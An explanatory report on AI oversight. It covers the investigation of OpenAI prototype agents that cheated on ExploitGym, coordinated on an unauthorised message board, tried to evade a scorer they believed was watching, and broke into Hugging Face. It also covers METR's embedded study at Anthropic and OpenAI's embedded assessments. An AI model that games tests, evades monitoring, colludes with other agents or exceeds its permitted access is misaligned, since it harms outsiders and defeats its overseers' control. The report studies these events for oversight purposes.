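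OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. It let the investigators quote 30 of the more than 100 pieces of raw reasoning in their private report, and it removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. It cited intellectual property as the reason for both restrictions. Wijk and colleagues said that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

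Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious or deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about the agents' goals.

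### What the agents were trying to do

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model proves that it has solved a task by submitting a piece of data called a flag. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce flags without solving anything. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated.

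OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received a perfect score. Instead they spent days trying to fool a scorer they had wrongly inferred from the paper, and their search for clues about how it worked led to the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI gives a different motive. It announced in July that the models had wanted the test's solutions, and its August report still describes agents looking for answers online. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30% mainly in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Nearly all showed some interest in both, and the investigators did not have time to check the classification carefully, so this is a difference in emphasis. It still matters for testing because an agent that learns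 how the examiner detects cheating could spoil later results too, beyond the one test result spoiled by stealing answers.

The agents generally understood that Hugging Face was off limits. One acknowledged this but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few limited their actions for ethical reasons, and at least one refused to join. A scan of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none tried.

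### The Senate hearing

In September, senators from both parties sent questions to OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hawley called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behaviour.

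Hawley also chaired a hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Chris Painter, METR's president, told the senators about the incident, mostly repeating the August findings. Liu reports that Painter said OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, whereas METR's report refers to tens of thousands. The report is the better source, although OpenAI had redacted the exact figures.

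Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development. When a senator asked him how far away AI systems were from reasoning in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, he answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before. This directly affects outside investigations like that of Wijk and colleagues, who depended on reading the agents' reasoning and were already unsure what some passages meant.

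Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, warned that many incidents with AI agents may never become public. The Hugging Face intrusion became public because the agents broke into an outside company, which noticed and published an account before it knew who was responsible. If an agent damaged only its developer's systems, there would be no outside victim to report it.

### How training may have reinforced the behaviour

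After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of the training runs that had produced the prototype. In these runs, models attempt tasks and receive a reward for success, which makes them more likely to repeat whatever they did. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools couldn't set one. It took administrator control of the computer, changed the time and again received the reward.

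OpenAI found that cheating and out-of-bounds probing became more common during training. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced this communication, which probably made a message board a more obvious option for the agents during the July test. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence comes only from OpenAI, because the agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the question.

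If OpenAI is right, a test of the finished model comes too late to catch harm during training. Agents in training used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on 13 May and again on 26 May, when they set up a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that these events were part of the July intrusion, but they show that a model can reach outsiders' accounts before there is a finished version to test.

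A test of the finished model can also miss the behaviour if it is run under the wrong conditions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. The instructions and software around the model had an even larger effect. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into outside systems could fall to less than 1% of its original level when it ran with the instructions and software that customers of its coding product use. An evaluator who tested the customer version on solvable tasks might have seen almost none of this behaviour.

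OpenAI has since committed to testing for misalignment throughout a model's life, including in models that it only uses internally or uses to train other models. It also tightened its network security. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers do not think better security alone will prevent similar incidents. The training findings support this view, since stronger security does not remove a model's tendency to look for ways around it.

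### Whether outside testers would have prevented it

The intrusion confirms METR's January 2025 warning that a model can endanger outsiders before its release. The prototype harmed Hugging Face and the owners of the other accounts, who had no part in OpenAI's test.

It is much less clear that an outside evaluator would have stopped the intrusion. A tester who gave the prototype impossible tasks in June would quite likely have seen it cheat and probe its surroundings, since METR had already seen other models cheat on very hard tasks. But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, when they found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They treated this as a security flaw, fixed it, reported it to the software's maker and let testing resume two days later. An evaluator's warning in June would have repeated much of what some people at OpenAI already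 knew.

The harm also happened during a test. An outside group running ExploitGym with the same safeguards removed would have needed better containment than OpenAI's to prevent it, and outside testing firms have had incidents of their own.

Better internal monitoring might have been enough to prevent the breach. OpenAI had mostly monitored the reasoning of agents that its staff used for coding, and had paid less attention to agents in training and tests. It reports that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has published a check of that claim, and an alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the right test, but the test continued. Outside evaluators could have helped at that point if they had been able to take their concerns past the on-call staff to someone with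 the authority to stop the run.

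## METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic, August to October 2026

While OpenAI was still investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, a few METR staff began an eleven-week stay at Anthropic to find out how much its models were speeding up its own research. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access of this kind.

### The pledges of September 2026

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that he urged AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He attributed recent advances mainly to recursive self-improvement, which he defined as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". He warned that, if left unchecked, this process could advance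 faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems.

Outsiders can't easily verify a promise to slow down, since a company could release fewer models while continuing its research at the same pace. Amodei proposed to solve this with embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his proposal that every frontier company give a team of evaluators, "such as METR", ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Assessing training would cover the stage at which OpenAI's prototype seems to have picked up its habits. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said at the time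 that he also supported the idea.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge by companies to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. On that description, the accord commits companies to much less than the essay calls for. A company that invited a testing firm in for a week before each launch could reasonably claim to have such a partner.

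### The terms announced on 15 October

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that the six can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

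METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material, and information about its models' architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

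As in its earlier work, METR takes no payment. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

In the announcement, Anthropic explained that it wants the public to be able to hold it accountable for its decisions, but that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Evaluators would therefore see the information on the public's behalf and publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding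 of a company's systems and the company's own.

### The study began before the pledge

METR published the results of its eleven weeks on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. The study's dates and terms suggest that it came from an arrangement older than the new access. The work started on 12 August, a month before Amodei's essay. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took about two and a half full-time staff. Some of them may belong to the team of six, but the study is separate from the standing team.

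The study's redaction terms were also far broader than the categories in Anthropic's October announcement, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR also did other work that autumn under older terms. Anthropic held a veto over Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's review of its risk report. METR's *Updates* dates that review to 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's publications. So the heavy redactions in the November study are probably a poor guide to how Anthropic will use its narrower rights.

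During its stay, METR also continued its ordinary pre-release evaluations, including one of Claude Mythos 5.1 that METR (2026) summarised on 1 September. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, with its reasoning visible. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic reviewed and edited it, and METR approved the final version. The longer study gave METR more time, more kinds of data and more people to question, and it limited Anthropic's rights over the text to removing material.

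### What METR looked at

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from AI doing research.

METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data that companies rarely show to anyone. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's list of this data in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The list includes metrics from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) and reinforcement learning (a later stage that uses rewards). METR also saw how much computing power Anthropic had used for training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica also lists staffing data and employee surveys.

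Each kind of data helps rule out a possible explanation. Training records, for instance, would show whether models had improved faster only because Anthropic used more computing power to train them. METR wrote that it could "confidently" exclude growth in training compute as the explanation.

### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that a computer program or another AI model can grade. METR was highly uncertain about it and, as Bot Mutiny reports, would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

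The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. The pace of progress is the slope of a line fitted to models' scores over time. METR estimated that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, as Chan and Huamani report, Anthropic's benchmark gains over the past year roughly matched those of the previous two years combined.

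That interval covers only the uncertainty that remains once a method of analysis is chosen. When METR tried other reasonable methods, its estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the recent improvement look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the combined figure a worse guide to Anthropic's real progress. The public data don't settle which is right, and the choice matters a lot because a pace of 1.4 times the old one is noticeable but well short of a doubling.

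Scores from models that Anthropic had not released raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. They also make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and kept the same pace before and after. Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can make a case for that view. Outsiders without the internal data had tended to guess low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

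Because METR published the graph, other people could test it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew it several ways and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. It also concluded that two of the unreleased models were probably other versions of models that Anthropic had released on the same dates. Each scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher than its public counterpart, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. This is one person's reading of a small number of data points, but it shows that METR's data can also be interpreted as a milder acceleration.

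### How much of the gain comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On a simple reading, if the pace has gone from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 and the pace without it would be 1.2. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain. It also thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025.

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up in the work researchers do. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.) Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that use computing power more efficiently. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate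 and total progress doubles, progress in methods has to triple, from 0.5 units to 1.5. If methods used to supply two-thirds, their pace has to rise 2.5 times. Cotra puts the increase at two to three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple economic model in which the two matter about equally and the computing power for experiments has not sped up. Progress in methods grows with the square root of work, so doubling progress takes four times as much work and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the amount of work needed. Cotra estimates roughly ten times as much work, with a wide margin of error, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of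 about 12 times from internal models.

The agreement with the staff's own figure is some evidence for the result, but people are bad at estimating how much a tool speeds them up. The result also depends heavily on the starting number. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, and still assuming that methods supplied half to two-thirds of earlier progress, the same calculation gives researchers a speed-up of only about three times, before allowing for harder ideas.

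There are other reasons for caution about the doubling. Benchmark tasks have clear answers, and Lorica points out that it isn't certain how far the findings apply to messier real-world work. A model might get much faster at fixing bugs when an automatic test can confirm the fix, but hardly better at choosing research projects. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might come soon. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would obviously stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

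Chan and Huamani report some disagreement within METR's team, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the central estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the study.

### What Anthropic removed

METR disclosed at the top of its report that it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details that could speed up other AI developers, which is a concern about competitors more than hackers.

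METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It wrote that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that was important for its conclusions. This is an improvement on the spring pilot, in which companies removed some supporting details without marking the removals. The disclosure is still limited, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep confidential.

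Several readers of the published report have picked out what is missing from the argument. The gaps affect each of its main conclusions:

| Conclusion | What the public has | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Progress has roughly doubled | The AECI scores and METR's estimates from them | A wide range of other evidence for the acceleration (Cotra) |
| AI accounts for most of the gain | METR's guess of about 80% | METR's reasons for believing it (Cotra) |
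| No obvious bottleneck lies ahead | The conclusion | The analysis of particular bottlenecks (Mowshowitz) |

The redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani.

The evidence is thinnest on AI's share of the speed-up, where readers need it most. Outsiders can dispute the slope of the AECI graph, as dprkay did, but they can't do the same for the 80% figure because METR's reasons for it are missing. AI's share determines whether the speed-up is likely to reinforce itself. A gain that came mostly from better data or a few clever hires might fade, but if it came mostly from AI, each better model should help to build the next one sooner.

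Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be right, since METR's conclusions rest partly on evidence that it could not print. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put the evidence together. The redacted evidence therefore doesn't all support the same conclusion. Such ambiguous evidence is also the kind that most needs review by other experts. Readers could reasonably trust METR to have read a single decisive measurement correctly, but interpreting this evidence depends much more on the judgement of the few people who saw it.

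The study's subject probably made heavy redaction likely. To explain how AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR would have to describe how Anthropic does research, and a rival could copy that. By contrast, the review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes dealt with misbehaving models, and Anthropic redacted nothing from it. Outsiders may learn more about how a company monitors its models than about how fast the models are improving.

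### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic had published its own view of the speed-up in August, in one of its regular risk reports. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that the company said AI had considerably sped up its research. Brinsa quotes the report's public wording, which adds "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read a private version of the same report alongside the public one. The two versions differed, according to Brinsa. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought it would have been more informative to describe the result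 as about two than as below two.

The public wording wasn't false if Anthropic's best estimate really was a little under two. But a reader would naturally have concluded that a doubling was still some way off, when Anthropic thought it might already have happened. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

A factor of two matters because Anthropic uses it as a threshold. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous, defines a level called "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, this level has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating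 the research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

The first condition concerns the progress of the models rather than how much faster employees feel. Staff could therefore report a 12-fold speed-up while their employer reported a speed-up of less than twofold, without either being wrong.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the acceleration study, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at the time. METR appears to mean the same factor of two.

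In the same week, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It stated in its filing for the sale that it "may imminently meet" the level of dramatic acceleration. Cotra interpreted METR's study and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already met it. The two assessments may differ by only months, but the difference matters if a company's commitments depend on whether it has reached that level. A company that applies its own threshold to its own confidential numbers has a lot of discretion in deciding when it has crossed that threshold.

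METR had anticipated some of this in its review of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. It objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration well before AI could do all the research by itself. It also found problems with a staff survey that Anthropic relied on, including a small sample and one missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own later tests of the model. Anthropic planned changes to the public report in response, and METR published a second version of its review to cover them.

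By the autumn, outside reviewers had moved from finding faults in a survey to comparing two versions of the same claim, which only someone with the private version could do.

### A trusted reader or a verdict on trust

The study supports two quite different views of embedded evaluators.

On the favourable view, the arrangement worked. An outside group with the relevant expertise saw the evidence, published a conclusion that Anthropic had not published itself, and told readers that most of the support for it was missing. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but accepted them if they were the price of having a report at all. He also gave Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation. It had no legal duty that he or METR pointed to, and it let METR contradict it in public in the month when it hoped to complete what might be the largest share offering in history. (How investors would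 take the news is hard to guess. A company whose models improve twice as fast may look more dangerous and also more valuable.)

Brinsa takes the opposite view, that the public received the conclusions without the evidence. Readers who think AI accounts for more or less than 80% of the gain can't check the reasoning, so they have to decide how far they trust METR. Anthropic had promised that evaluators would share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions, but in this study they shared the conclusions and only some of the evidence. The study narrowed the gap between what METR and Anthropic know, but did much less to inform everybody else.

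People already disagreed about how much to trust METR. Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges argued that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic because it was not independent enough, it had too few staff, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it held. On independence, Gyges quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

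METR's November publications weaken the first of these objections. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have written that the company's public report understated the acceleration, or that the company may have passed its own warning threshold in July. Still, readers can't check whether METR was equally frank about everything it saw. The staffing objection is partly about money, and METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months. Even so, two and a half people's time is not much for scrutinizing a company whose pace of research METR believes has doubled.

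The objection about authority remains unanswered. Anthropic compared METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. Those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't remove them for writing a report it dislikes. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Under the October terms, it can publish without permission, but it can't stop a training run, order a correction to a risk report or insist on staying.

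Mowshowitz suggested that Congress demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary, so that more of the evidence could be checked without giving it to competitors. Legislators and their advisers could then judge whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. A second evaluator with the same access could make much the same check, and would also show whether other experts interpret the ambiguous data as METR did.

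## OpenAI's embedded assessments, November 2026

On 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after details of the Hugging Face attack had shaken the field and Anthropic had announced its own plan. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on much narrower terms.

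Apollo Research, one of the four, had argued in late September that the wider access was necessary. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that tests of a finished model miss both behaviour that arises earlier in development, as in the Hugging Face incident, and weaknesses in a company's own procedures. A day later, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations could still achieve little if evaluators had too few resources or if the company gave their findings little weight in its decisions.

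### Three dismissals in October

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over an allegation that they had shared confidential information with METR. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. If the allegation is true, OpenAI had an understandable reason to act, because the limits in an agreement with outsiders mean very little unless the company's own staff respect them.

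About a week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They said that the investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for it during the work. They also said that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood, and that close communication with the investigators had been essential to building trust.

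Balesni had been in contact with outsiders for another reason. He was working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, which was hard to do without talking to other organisations. The letter states that he coordinated this work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's explanation, which has little to do with METR, is that she had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says she then opened a sensitive message by accident, because the executive's inbox and her own appeared as one, and reported this within minutes.

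All three denied leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They also mentioned an allegation about a board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised that allegation with them.

For Korbak and Balesni, at least, the dispute is more about what the rules allowed than about what happened. Neither denies extensive contact with outsiders. An outside observer would need to see the messages and the policies in force at the time to know who is right. But the three were probably right that the dismissals would make other employees more cautious. The METR and Redwood investigators had relied on conversations with OpenAI's researchers, and employees who aren't sure what they may tell evaluators will tell them less, whatever the agreement permits.

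Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep Altman's pledge and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They feared that the company would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI did not end its work with METR.

### The four agreements

OpenAI announced the agreements on 16 November. Besides Apollo and METR, the assessors were Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Depending on the assessment, the assessors can see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

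This is a change from 2025, when OpenAI by default gave outsiders access only to models it meant to release. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the terms of the agreement were confidential. Apollo and Transluce have now described their terms publicly.

The rows below for Apollo and Transluce rely mainly on their own announcements, and the rows for METR and Goodfire rely mainly on OpenAI's. A dash means the terms are unclear on that point.

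| Assessor | Team and duration | What it assesses | Unreleased models or checkpoints | Contact with staff | Payment | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone could tell | Selected unreleased models and training checkpoints | Pre-approved employees; others only with OpenAI's involvement | OpenAI supplies computing power; any fee is unclear | Two public reports; OpenAI may request removal of confidential information |
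| METR | — | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of monitoring may follow | Checkpoints from that run | — | None, under METR's usual policy | Publishes after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | At least one internal-only model | A point of contact; the rest is unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | One public report; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
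| Goodfire | — | What happens inside models during training | Models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers | — | Publishes findings as the work progresses |

Goodfire's role involves less outside scrutiny than the others'. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to fix problems in training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but most of what Goodfire finds may never be made public.

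The other three assessments complement one another fairly well. METR is looking for misbehaviour in one training run, and Transluce will check whether OpenAI's tests would catch such misbehaviour. Apollo planned to follow one danger, models covertly working against their developers, through training, testing and internal use.

### A model that Transluce can study but not write about

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers didn't intend. If a test finds no deception, either the model is honest or the test is poor, and Transluce's job is to help determine which. Its staff will study the tests that OpenAI applies after a model's main training, read many transcripts from earlier runs, and see documents in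 which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests on the models available to them.

OpenAI has used this kind of review before. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model with further training. It asked outsiders to criticise its method rather than repeat the experiment, because few of them had the necessary equipment. OpenAI reported that it changed the final procedure after their feedback.

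Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and to their raw chains of thought. But it can publish results only about released models. Suppose OpenAI's deception test works well on released models but misses obvious lies by the internal one. Transluce could then report only the first result, and readers would trust the test too much. Transluce can disclose whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, but it is unclear how much this would let it reveal about the internal model.

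The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, so somebody above OpenAI's management would learn that the test had failed. But the arrangement doesn't help people outside OpenAI. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce had studied that model in June 2026 on these terms and found that it broke into other computers when it was stuck on a task, Transluce could have told the committee but could not have published the finding for the companies whose systems were at risk.

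It isn't clear whether the same ban applies to the other assessors. It might, since OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts treated the outputs of all unreleased models as confidential. But Apollo has announced a public report that covers internal deployment, and the limits it describes apply to confidential information in general, not to a whole class of models. METR is studying training checkpoints, which customers normally never see. A complete ban would leave METR with little to publish unless OpenAI had first released the finished model and agreed to count its checkpoints as released too.

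So the bar is probably specific to Transluce, at least in that form. The difference may be smaller in practice, because OpenAI can ask the others to remove confidential information and could argue that a result about an unreleased model is confidential. Apollo's terms offer some protection. Mowshowitz quotes its statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because the finding is unfavourable. OpenAI's protocols also include disclosure periods, during which it can ask an assessor to delay publication.

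### Publishing what employees say

Before Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff, it must either get an attestation (a formal statement from OpenAI that the information is correct) or confirm the information independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in October, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or evidence such as the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

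The rule is sensible because engineers can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a casual remark shouldn't appear in a public report as a fact about the company. But Apollo can only establish a fact independently if it has access to the relevant records. With narrower access, it depends more on OpenAI to confirm things that OpenAI might prefer not to confirm.

The rules about whom Apollo can talk to may matter even more. NPR reports that OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to talk to Apollo. If anyone else approaches the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't easily tell Apollo about a problem without the company finding out. After the dismissals in October, few people at OpenAI are likely to test this rule. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

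The attestation rule and the list of approved employees give staff a clearer idea of what is allowed, which solves one problem that Korbak and his colleagues complained of. OpenAI may have written these rules in response to the alleged leak to METR. The order of events fits, but a company with valuable secrets might have written much the same rules anyway.

### METR and the largest training run

METR's first assessment comes closest to addressing whether reinforcement learning trains bad behavior into OpenAI's models, a question the Hugging Face investigation had to leave out.

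METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, says the company is giving METR access to checkpoints from the run, transcripts from training and testing, and its monitoring records. METR can give the same task to an early and a late checkpoint and see whether the later one cheats more. If it does, METR can check the training transcripts in between for rewards that might have taught the model to cheat. METR could not run such tests on the deactivated prototype.

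Within this one run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This freedom is valuable because OpenAI's first selection of transcripts in the summer missed most of the relevant activity. The main weakness is the restriction to a single run. The largest run doesn't necessarily produce the worst behaviour, and the Hugging Face prototype was only about the size of a model that OpenAI was already selling.

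METR had already completed a three-week exercise at OpenAI. A second assessment would test the company's monitoring. OpenAI described its agreement to the second assessment as preliminary.

### Disputes and refusals

An embedded assessor often finds partway through its work that it needs a document nobody anticipated. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree about access or a redaction, Transluce first raises it with its contact at OpenAI. The dispute can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, and if that isn't sufficient, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

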